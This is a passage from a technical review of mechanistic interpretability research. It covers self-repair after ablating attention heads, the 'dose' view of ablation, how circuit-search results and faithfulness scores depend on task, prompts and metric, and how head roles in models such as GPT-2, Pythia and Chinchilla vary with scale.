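Backup and erasure can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured them separately in GPT-2 XL after zeroing ten retrieval heads, which bring forward information from earlier in the prompt. Total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from a net increase in the contributions of components other than copy suppression heads. The paper also found compensation in Pythia-410M after storing each of the heads' weights in only 4 bits, which distorts the heads but leaves them active. Self-repair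 can therefore occur even when a component is not deleted outright.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair can happen without a component switching on after damage. A later component may always respond to an earlier one at a fixed rate, contributing more whenever the earlier signal weakens. An ablation reveals this relationship by changing the signal.

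To measure the change, they pair each prompt with a counterpart that has the opposite answer. Let *a(x)* be the earlier component's activation on the prompt and *a(x′)* its activation on the counterpart. With *m* as the midpoint of the two and *Δ = a(x′) − a(x)*, setting the activation to a value *v* delivers the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 gives the component the value it has on the opposite prompt. In the earlier example with "keys" and "key", the activation was 5 for the plural and 3 for the singular, so *m* is 4 and *Δ* is −2 on the plural prompt. Mean ablation is a dose of 0, and resampling from "key" is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −4 on the plural prompt and +4 on the singular prompt, both well outside the normal range.

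Within the range from −1 to 1, Ahmad and colleagues model the contribution of a later component *r* as a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope *γᵣ* measures how the component responds to the earlier signal. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. Suppose a counterweight has an own term of 0.1 and a slope of −0.3. It contributes −0.2 in the intact model, 0.1 under mean ablation (a dose of 0) and 0.4 when the opposite activation is swapped in (a dose of −1). Its contribution therefore rises by 0.3 under mean ablation and by 0.6 under the swap, although the component follows the same rule both times.

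Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the dose to these neurons and measured 81 later directions, chosen because the weights linked them to words about truth or falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough figure, though the two measures differ.

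They also returned to GPT-2 small and varied the dose to two of its name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they could test responded linearly to the dose, all with negative slopes. The copy suppression head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, while the five backup heads among the seven had slopes between −0.018 and −0.127. Mean ablation delivered a median dose close to 0 for both name movers, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs with one head and 8% with the other. A single ablation method can therefore deliver very different doses across prompts as well as across models.

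### Whether the dose account replaces self-repair

The dose account explains self-repair differently, but it doesn't change how much self-repair reduces the effect of an ablation. If a later component contributes 0.3 more after an ablation, the total effect is 0.3 smaller than it would otherwise be, whether the component switched on or followed a fixed slope. Two models with the same direct effect can still give different ablation results if their slopes differ.

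The account also overlaps with earlier work. The earlier idea of erasure already involves opposition that is present in the intact model and disappears when its target does. Rushing and Nanda had warned that self-repair may be a by-product of other mechanisms. Ahmad and colleagues add evidence that the response is often proportional to the lost signal, which makes it less likely that a component stays inactive until the damage reaches a threshold. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they fitted lines to averages over many prompts. If each prompt had its own threshold, averaging could smooth the steps into something close to a line.

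A straight line doesn't rule out a dormant backup, either. In Gong and colleagues' small example, the backup's contribution, measured as *Y* with the backup minus *Y* without it, is 1 − *q*. This is a straight line with a slope of −1, but the backup contributes nothing in the intact model, where *q* is 1, and fully replaces the main component when *q* is 0.

Gong and colleagues report that GPT-2 small's backup heads have a combined direct contribution of +0.57 in the intact model. As a group, the heads already support the correct name, so "opposition" is also a poor description of them. A negative slope means only that a head contributes less when the name movers' signal is stronger. The two studies measured contributions differently, but their results are compatible if the backup heads always help and help more when the name movers are missing.

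The dose account therefore narrows the repair account but doesn't replace it. It gives good reason to doubt that compensation usually begins only after damage, and shows why the measured amount of compensation depends on the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out that some components become active only under ablation. Their main evidence comes from one task, with answers read at a single position, and the lines no longer fit at doses beyond −1.

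### Does compensation grow with model size?

Self-repair occurs in small and large models, but these studies don't establish that it offsets a larger share of the damage in larger models. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across the sizes they tested and reported no trend. Their data are poorly suited to finding one because repair varied widely between heads, and they considered repair as a fraction of the direct effect too unstable to summarise. Gong and colleagues' results on eight additional models show that conditional effects occur outside GPT-2, but their tests compare ways of choosing heads and don't measure the share of damage each model offsets. Ahmad and colleagues used different tasks for GPT-2 small and for their larger models, so a difference in slopes could reflect the task rather than model size.

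Extra layers could either reduce or increase the effect of removing an early head. A deeper model has more components after that head that might compensate for its loss, but also more that might depend on its output and fail without it. Separately, circuits might spread over more heads in larger models, which would reduce the effect of removing any one head.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* compares more directly how much models of different sizes offset similar damage to their retrieval heads. It expresses the amount offset as a percentage of each model's normal logit difference. The paper argues that compression does more harm as models grow, which is a reason not to assume that larger models repair more. But greater harm doesn't by itself mean weaker repair, because compression may also distort a larger model's heads more.

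A smaller ablation effect in a larger model is therefore ambiguous. A drop of 0.3 could come from a head with a direct effect of 1.0 if later components make up for 70% of the loss, or from a head with a direct effect of 0.375 if they make up for 20%. In the first case, the head may have the same role in both models, with only the response of later components changing. In the second, the head itself contributes less in the larger model. For heads that write to the output, measuring the direct effect in both models can distinguish these cases. Heads that act mainly through later components have small direct effects, so the researcher also has to measure how those components change when the head is ablated.

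## How the result depends on task, prompts and metric

An ablation effect is an average over a set of prompts on a particular score. Let *M* be the intact model, *M₋c* the same model with component *c* ablated, *D* the distribution that the prompts come from and *s* the score. The experiment then estimates

$$\text{effect}(c; D, s) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[s(M,x) - s(M_{-c},x)\big]$$

A researcher who changes *D* or *s* estimates a different quantity, even if the model, component and replacement value stay the same. For example, BERT relied on the grammatical number stored at the subject, but not in sentences where another verb also revealed that number. Calling a component "the agreement head" is a claim about its effect across many distributions, but a single experiment covers only one of them.

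### One component on several tasks

A Mamba layer passes its input through a short convolution, which mixes each position with the three before it, and then through a recurrent state that carries information further. In 2025, Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba uses the convolution to continue repeated sequences. Jiang trained small Mamba networks with and without the convolution on the permutation, parity and bracket tasks described earlier.

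| Task | Accuracy from guessing | Change without the convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 16.7% | −12.64 points |
| Parity | 50% | −6.83 points |
| Bracket depth | 9.1% | +4.04 points (not significant) |

Jiang suggests that the convolution helps most when the order of neighbouring symbols matters. That fits permutations, where order changes the answer, and brackets, where the depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. It fits parity less well, because the number of 1s doesn't depend on their order.

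The effect varies less between tasks than Jiang suggests. Jiang reports that it varies by more than an order of magnitude, but the two significant effects differ by less than a factor of two. They are even closer as shares of above-chance accuracy, at about 27% on parity and 40% on permutations, if the permutation baseline is close to the 48.2% that the standard Mamba reached. Jiang also compares separately trained networks, which may learn different solutions, as in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments. The bracket result therefore doesn't show that a network trained with a convolution doesn't use the convolution.

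*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other experiments that found the same parts at work in different tasks. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the circuit for the task with John and Mary shared about 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for naming the colour of an object in a list. In Llama-2 7B, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that heads identified on pattern continuation alone retained over 90% accuracy on every subtask of a written reasoning problem.

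These results support the idea that heads have general roles, such as copying an earlier word, but not that a head has the same effect everywhere. Merullo and colleagues compared whole heads and ran one search per task. A shared head may also function differently in each case, since Franco and colleagues (2026) found that the same name-mover head carried different internal signals under different prompt templates. Two circuits will also overlap if both contain heads that most tasks need, as Li and Subramani's ablations of other tasks' circuits suggested.

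### One task with different prompts

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to answer with the target. In each of four conditions, the words came from a different frequency band in Pythia's training text. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The researchers searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Their search algorithm, ACDC, goes through the connections between heads and MLPs and deletes those whose ablation barely changes the output.

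The table gives the overlap between circuits, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number of distinct connections in either circuit. It also shows the result of adding the connections found in only one condition to the core of connections found in all five.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on that band | Accuracy gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
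| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

The paper concludes that there is "one mechanism", even though circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, which could suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently. It bases this conclusion mainly on two results. First, connections that appeared only in one band's circuits helped almost as much on the other bands. Second, in the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit.

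A control experiment shows that the method can detect separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six networks, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention and table lookup on MLPs. The circuits for the two tasks overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same task. Connections specific to one task gave no benefit on the other.

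Another test in the paper is less informative. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the answer followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts were in the same band. However, these figures come from the layer where copying worked best, at or near the end of the network. Jiang notes of a similar experiment that copying the final layer's output at the answer position transfers the answer automatically, so success there is weak evidence about how the model computed it.

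Transfer between bands was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. In a second experiment, on the choice between "is" and "are", the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Even so, copying rare words may require connections that copying common words does not. The evidence that the bands share a large core is therefore stronger than the evidence that their computation is identical. The study also did not test whether the bands differ in the token positions or features they use within a component.

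### Different heads, similar damage

In Mamba-2, a head is a group of channels that share one gate, which controls how strongly each token is written into the recurrent state. The gates open unusually wide at boundary tokens such as the start-of-text marker. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) selects heads by this response in two ways. Set A contains heads that respond to the start-of-text marker but not to the other kinds of token tested, and set B contains the heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set has 254 heads, and only 13 are in both.

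Removing either set did far more damage than removing random heads. To check whether the shared heads explained this, Jiang and Zhang also removed only the heads unique to each set. The table shows how much more each removal increased prediction loss, in nats, than removing the same number of random heads. A negative value means removing the random heads increased loss more.

| Model and predicted tokens | A | B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
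|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first eight tokens | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, first eight tokens | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

The last row is the only one in which both sets remain more important than random heads after the shared heads are excluded. In the third row, removing set B does more damage than removing random heads only because of the 13 heads it shares with set A. The low overlap therefore makes the two sets look more independent than they are, although the effect is not confined to either set.

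The last row doesn't show that the model has two alternative mechanisms either. If set A computes something that set B then uses, removing A or B breaks the same computation. Removing just one of two interchangeable mechanisms should do little damage, as with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small.

The table also shows that, without the shared heads, set B matters more than random heads for the first eight tokens in the smaller model, while set A does in the larger one. A researcher who used only one selection rule could wrongly conclude that the effect had appeared or disappeared with scale, when it had moved between heads that different rules select.

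### Repeated searches

A circuit search can give different results even when the model, the task and the frequency band stay the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues found three circuits for each band. In Pythia-70M, 68% to 73% of connections appeared in all three, compared with 21% to 27% in Pythia-1.4B. The circuits still performed almost equally well, keeping 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy on average when tested on the prompts from another search.

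Overlap falls partly because the circuits make up a smaller share of the largest model. They contain 30.9% of all connections in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest, so random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.18 and 0.01. Relative to chance, the circuits overlap more in the largest model than in the smallest.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies by Méloux and colleagues. One found that the scores used in gradient-based searches vary widely between inputs. The other listed every possible circuit in very small networks and found many that reproduced the behaviour without error. The number of such circuits grew rapidly with network size. If this extends to language models, a component may be missing from a larger model's circuit only because the search selected an interchangeable one.

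The remedy is to repeat the search and keep the connections that appear in most of the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. The searches can take a lot of computation; finding their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours.

### Scores that hide disagreement

Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, or how closely it matches the full model when everything outside it is ablated. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, calculate it from average logit differences:

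$$F = \frac{\bar m_{\text{circuit}} - \bar m_{\text{empty}}}{\bar m_{\text{model}} - \bar m_{\text{empty}}}$$

The empty circuit is the model with every candidate component or connection ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit gives the right answer the same average advantage as the full model does, and a score above 1 means that the advantage is larger. Zhang and colleagues tested four circuits for GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. Researchers had built one by hand, and the other three came from ACDC, EAP-IG (a gradient-based search) and Edge Pruning (which learns which connections to keep).

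| Circuit | *F*, mean ablation | *F*, resampling | *F*, optimal ablation | Model errors reproduced, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 | 11.4% |

EAP-IG scores closest to 1 under mean ablation, while Edge Pruning scores closest under resampling, where the manual circuit's score falls to 0.644. A 2024 study by Miller and colleagues also found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on the ablation method.

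Average agreement can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, as the last column shows. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Under mean ablation, the four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Because errors are rare, a rule that always picks the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

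Some of this gap arises because errors tend to have small margins, so a small change in the logits can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that had equally small margins. With this matching, agreement on correct answers for one set of science questions in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. But on the task with John and Mary, every circuit still reproduced errors less often than correct answers.

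Components outside the manual circuit cause many of the errors that the circuit fails to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues used separate data to choose 63 combinations of a head and a token position, then restored them. On a new test set with 225 errors, the share reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The median random extension of similar structure reproduced 29.3% of the errors. Averaging ablation results over typical prompts could have made the restored heads look irrelevant, because they affect accuracy mainly when the model is close to choosing the wrong name.

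Incidental wording also mattered on these prompts. With the restored heads, the circuit reproduced 137 more errors. The researchers then replaced the information those heads took from the object word, such as "bone", with what they would have taken from "snack". The names and sentence structure stayed the same, but the circuit chose the right name in 107 of the 137 cases.

Counting whole components can also hide disagreement. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even those the search deleted. For the core that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in all five conditions, this added 22 percentage points of accuracy in Pythia-70M and 85 in Pythia-1.4B, so the looser test overstates the core's accuracy far more in the larger model.

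### Hard for one model, easy for another

The choice of score matters most when a task is hard for a small model and trivial for a large one. Suppose a small and a large model answer the same five prompts, and ablating a head in each lowers the logit difference by 1 on every prompt. Before ablation, the small model's logit differences are −1, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and the large model's are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5.

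| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after ablation | 80% → 40% | 100% → 100% |
| Fall in mean logit difference | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fall as a share of the original mean | 100% | 25% |

The head matters only in the small model, equally in both, or four times as much in the small one, depending on the measure. Log-probability does not fully solve this problem, because the effect of the same fall in logit difference depends on where it starts. In a choice between two answers, a fall from 1 to 0 lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.38, while a fall from 4 to 3 lowers it by only 0.03. The choice of measure also affects claims about in-context learning, which researchers quantify in two ways.

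On the copying task, Pythia-70M got 30% to 67% of prompts right, depending on the frequency band, while the four larger models got at least 92.9% right in every band. Connections specific to one band kept 81% of their benefit on other bands in Pythia-70M and 93% to 97% in the larger models. Small models may treat rare and common words more differently than larger models do, or the search may be less reliable in a model that can barely do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues lean toward the second explanation.

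A harsh ablation can reduce accuracy to nearly zero in large models as well. When the researchers switched from resampling to zero ablation, the connections specific to one band no longer helped that band more than the others. But in the three largest models, accuracy was close to zero, and adding the connections raised it by at most 0.4 points. This left almost no room for a difference to appear, so its absence is weak evidence that the bands use the same computation.

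Comparing significance tests can also create a false contrast between sizes. In the experiment with "is" and "are", the circuits in Pythia-410M did 1.9 points better on their own band under resampling, which was significant, and 0.2 points better under zero ablation, which was not. But a direct test found no significant difference between the two results (p = 0.22). Similarly, a significant effect in a small model and a non-significant one in a large model don't show that the effects differ, so the researcher has to test the difference itself.

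Pooling models of different sizes can also produce a correlation that doesn't appear within individual models. Across all five Pythia models, circuits that kept a larger fraction of the connections also shared a larger proportion of them across conditions. The rank correlation was 0.96 across the pooled models but averaged 0.01 within individual models. The pooled correlation reflects differences between models, so it can't be used to predict which circuits in a given model will share a larger proportion of their connections.

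Using only prompts that both models answer correctly removes the worst floor effects, but the large model may still have much wider margins. It also excludes prompts that either model gets wrong, and Zhang and colleagues found that omitted heads mattered most on errors. A fairer comparison would use prompts of varying difficulty and compare the models where their margins are similar. The two models would then answer different prompts, so the researcher would have to check that the ablation effect doesn't depend on whatever makes some prompts harder.

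## Attention heads and circuits across model sizes

The strongest evidence that circuits found in small models recur in larger ones comes from Tigges and colleagues, who studied four simple tasks.

### Four simple tasks in Pythia

Two of the tasks are familiar: choosing "Mary" after the sentence about John and Mary, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. In the third, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the fourth, it should prefer "he" to "she" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't".

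Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at snapshots throughout training. They used EAP-IG, which estimates from gradients how much the score would change if one connection carried an activation from a prompt with a different answer. Testing every connection directly would have been more accurate, but the computation required grows with model size. They kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance, so a circuit may omit components responsible for up to a fifth of that performance.

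The same kinds of head appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Successor heads, which raise the probability of "12" after "11" or "Friday" after "Thursday", formed at about the same time and contribute to the task with years. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task with John and Mary. Copy suppression heads developed at more varied speeds.

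The researchers tested whether the algorithm recurred only for the task with John and Mary, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (The 70-million-parameter model never learns this task.) The algorithm has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" instead of "John".
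3. Name movers copy "Mary" to the output, while copy suppression heads lower the score of a name that has already appeared.

To measure each step, the researchers used path patching, which changes one component's output but lets the change reach the answer only through chosen later components. They then calculated

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{effect of the heads with known roles}}{\text{effect of all heads that could influence this step}}$$

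Name movers and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the last step, and the shares for the other steps were generally above 50%. These shares stayed fairly stable during training, even when individual heads changed roles. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit, unlike the others, had no duplicate-token heads.

The known heads can account for the same share of the total effect in two models even when ablating them does much more damage in one. If they account for 0.7 out of a total effect of 1.0 in one model and 0.14 out of 0.2 in another, their share is 70% in both, but removing them does five times as much damage in the first.

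Individual heads did not keep their roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its function late in training, as a head in layer 11 became a stronger successor head. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance stable during such changes, but they did not test this.

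Circuits also tended to contain more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for both the names and verbs tasks, and 0.6 for the pronouns task. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the trend is significant for the years task and only suggestive for the others. Tigges and colleagues think more heads take on the same role in larger models, in which case removing any one of them should do less damage.

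Copy suppression heads lower the logit of the correct name in GPT-2 small but of the wrong name in Pythia. In Pythia, both names already have high scores before these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that appeared more often. If a head lowers one name's logit by 1, removing it raises the difference between the correct and wrong names' logits by 1 in GPT-2 small and lowers it by 1 in Pythia. Someone looking only at ablation effects might conclude that the two heads have opposite functions. However, GPT-2 small is close in size to Pythia-160M, so this reversal reflects a difference between model families and isn't evidence of an effect of scale.

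### Ways in which two circuits can match

These results show that two circuits can be alike in some respects but not others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which a finding might carry over from one model to another. The last column shows how they apply to Pythia.

| Axis | What the two models share | Evidence from Pythia |
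|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Name movers, copy suppression heads and S-inhibition heads at every size from 160M to 2.8B |
| Developmental | The point in training at which they appear | Name movers form after 2 to 8 billion tokens |
| Positional | The absolute or relative depth at which they sit | Limited, even between training runs of one size |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | S-inhibition heads guide name movers at each size tested |
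| Configurational | The geometry of their weights or activations | Neither Trott nor Tigges and colleagues compared this |

The evidence on position comes from Trott's own experiment. After the original Pythia suite, researchers released nine runs with different random starts for each of four small sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In each run, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token and measured the share of attention they gave it.

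The heads formed at very similar points in training across all four model sizes. A single curve fitted to all four sizes explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score, which rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Their locations varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and locations showed only limited agreement between sizes.

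A finding can therefore fail to replicate at the level of individual heads even when two models differ only in their random starting weights. If the same head doesn't have the same role in a larger model, that is only weak evidence about the effect of size. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads affect the models' predictions in the same way.

Trott's functional axis corresponds to role replication, and the positional axis is closest to component replication. None of the five axes covers effect replication, because two heads can perform the same function, form at the same time and connect to the same components while one affects performance far more than the other. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether an ablation effect carries over.

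### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

Pythia's results don't show whether the methods work on much larger models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested them on Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. It examined how the model produces the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer's text.

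Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component contributed directly to the answer, examined attention patterns and patched activations. They found a small set of heads and MLPs that produce the answer letter. In an informal summary, they wrote that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale", although the engineering was laborious.

Explaining what these heads compute was harder. An attention head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can attend to. The match between query and key determines how much attention a position receives, and the value determines what the head copies from it. With ordinary answer letters, the researchers could compress all three into far smaller spaces without reducing performance. The queries and keys seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as second or third. But when the researchers replaced the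 usual letters with random labels, this explained only part of the heads' behaviour.

The study is evidence that researchers can locate important components in a large model. It examined only one model, so it doesn't establish that a smaller model's circuit recurs in a larger one. The random-label result also shows a difficulty in comparing circuits across models, because two heads might appear to have the same role on standard questions but behave differently when the labels change.

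### Two kinds of head behind in-context learning

The clearest evidence that an ablation effect changes with size comes from in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", the model should continue with "short". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two explanations of this ability in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

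One explanation is that the model relies on induction heads. When a token appears a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises the probability that the same token will follow again. Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. A head's induction score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token the model should predict next.

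The other explanation relies on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find them, the researchers first averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small", and replaced the head's output with the saved average. The function-vector score is

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a_t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

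where *p̃* is the shuffled prompt, *ā_t* is head *a*'s average output for task *t*, and *f(…)[y]* is the model's output for the right answer *y*. A high score means that inserting the head's usual output restores some of the right answer's lost support. This already involves an intervention, whereas the induction score describes only an attention pattern.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are related. In most models, the top function-vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

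This relationship can confound an ablation study. Suppose that head A only continues repetitions, head C only represents the task, and head B does both. A researcher who removes the heads with the highest induction scores removes A and B, and might blame the loss of induction for damage that came from losing B's other function. Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation "with exclusion". They removed the heads with the highest induction scores but skipped any in the top 2% for function vectors, and likewise skipped the top 2% for induction when they removed function-vector heads.

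They replaced the chosen heads' outputs with their averages and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on accuracy. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. Setting the heads' outputs to zero or replacing them with those of other heads led to the same conclusions.

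The equal effects at 70 million parameters call for some caution because that model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in Pythia-6.9B. Its function-vector scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for function-vector heads to form. If so, the effects may change with size partly because larger models have a mechanism that the smallest one lacks.

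The strength of the heads doesn't explain the trend among larger models, because function-vector scores showed no clear relationship with size. They were highest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B and low in Llama 2 7B. Adding the heads' average outputs to prompts with shuffled answers restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, including some smaller and some larger than Pythia-2.8B, but not in Pythia-2.8B itself. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that head width matters, since this model's heads are unusually narrow for its size.

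On Trott's axes, induction heads are similar in many ways across model sizes. Heads with high induction scores exist throughout the size range. In the Pythia models, they form at around step 1,000 of 143,000, before function-vector heads form at around step 16,000. Induction heads also tend to lie in somewhat earlier layers than function-vector heads. Many heads start as induction heads and later become function-vector heads, which helps explain why the two scores are related. The researchers saw no heads change in the opposite direction. The effect of removing induction heads on accuracy does not hold across model sizes.

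This result shows that heads with a strong function-vector role and little induction are important by themselves. It doesn't prove that large models ignore induction heads when they learn from examples, because the surviving function-vector heads might make up for the removed induction heads, and the study did not measure self-repair. Exclusion also leaves the heads with both functions in place, so we can't tell which function the model depends on in them.

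### Why the earlier claim about induction heads was different

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads drive in-context learning. They measured it differently, by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference and calculate it as

$$\text{token-loss difference} = \mathcal{L}_{50} - \mathcal{L}_{500}$$

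where *L* is the prediction loss at that position. A larger value means that the model benefits more from the additional context. Part of that benefit comes from repetition, since a name that occurs early in a document often occurs again. An induction head can copy such a name, but copying alone won't give the antonym of "tall" if "short" isn't in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with this measure on 10,000 texts from the Pile. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had about the same effect as removing random heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. The choice of measure therefore affects both which heads look more important and how their relative importance changes with model size.

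Scale also contributed to the disagreement. According to Yin and Steinhardt, the original ablations used models with one to three layers and no MLPs, while later studies that found a role for induction heads in few-shot tasks did not separate them from function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason for the conflict. The original finding may well be correct for predicting long texts, but it doesn't extend to learning a task from ten examples in a large model.

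### Training data can change the trend

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile. For each size, they trained one version on natural text and three others with added sequences of 20 random tokens. The tokens were repeated in the same order in one version, in reverse order in another, and in an even mix of both in the third. The added sequences were most frequent at the start of training and disappeared by the end. All versions of a given size used the same amount of computation, but larger models trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

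The researchers then removed the strongest induction heads from each layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads. The table shows how much more the induction heads mattered on 19 few-shot tasks, in percentage points of the intact model's score. The brackets give the change after removing induction heads, then the change after removing random heads.

| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
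|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.6 (−22.6, +17.0) | 10.4 (−14.6, −4.2) | 15.5 (−19.5, −4.0) |
| With repeats in the same order | 12.2 (−4.9, +7.3) | 14.1 (−10.3, +3.8) | 11.9 (−14.5, −2.6) |
| With repeats in reverse order | 10.6 (−5.3, +5.3) | 7.1 (−8.3, −1.2) | 13.6 (−12.9, +0.7) |
| With both | 19.2 (−19.2, 0.0) | 12.5 (−12.5, 0.0) | 4.7 (−8.7, −4.0) |

The damage from removing induction heads shows no common trend with model size, even among models that have the same design and sizes and differ only in their training text. When that text contains repeats in the same order, the damage nearly triples from the smallest model to the largest, but the difference from removing random heads stays roughly constant. When it contains both kinds of repeat, the damage falls by more than half. The exact ordering is uncertain because the figures have no error ranges, and a 17% improvement after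 removing random heads suggests that they are noisy.

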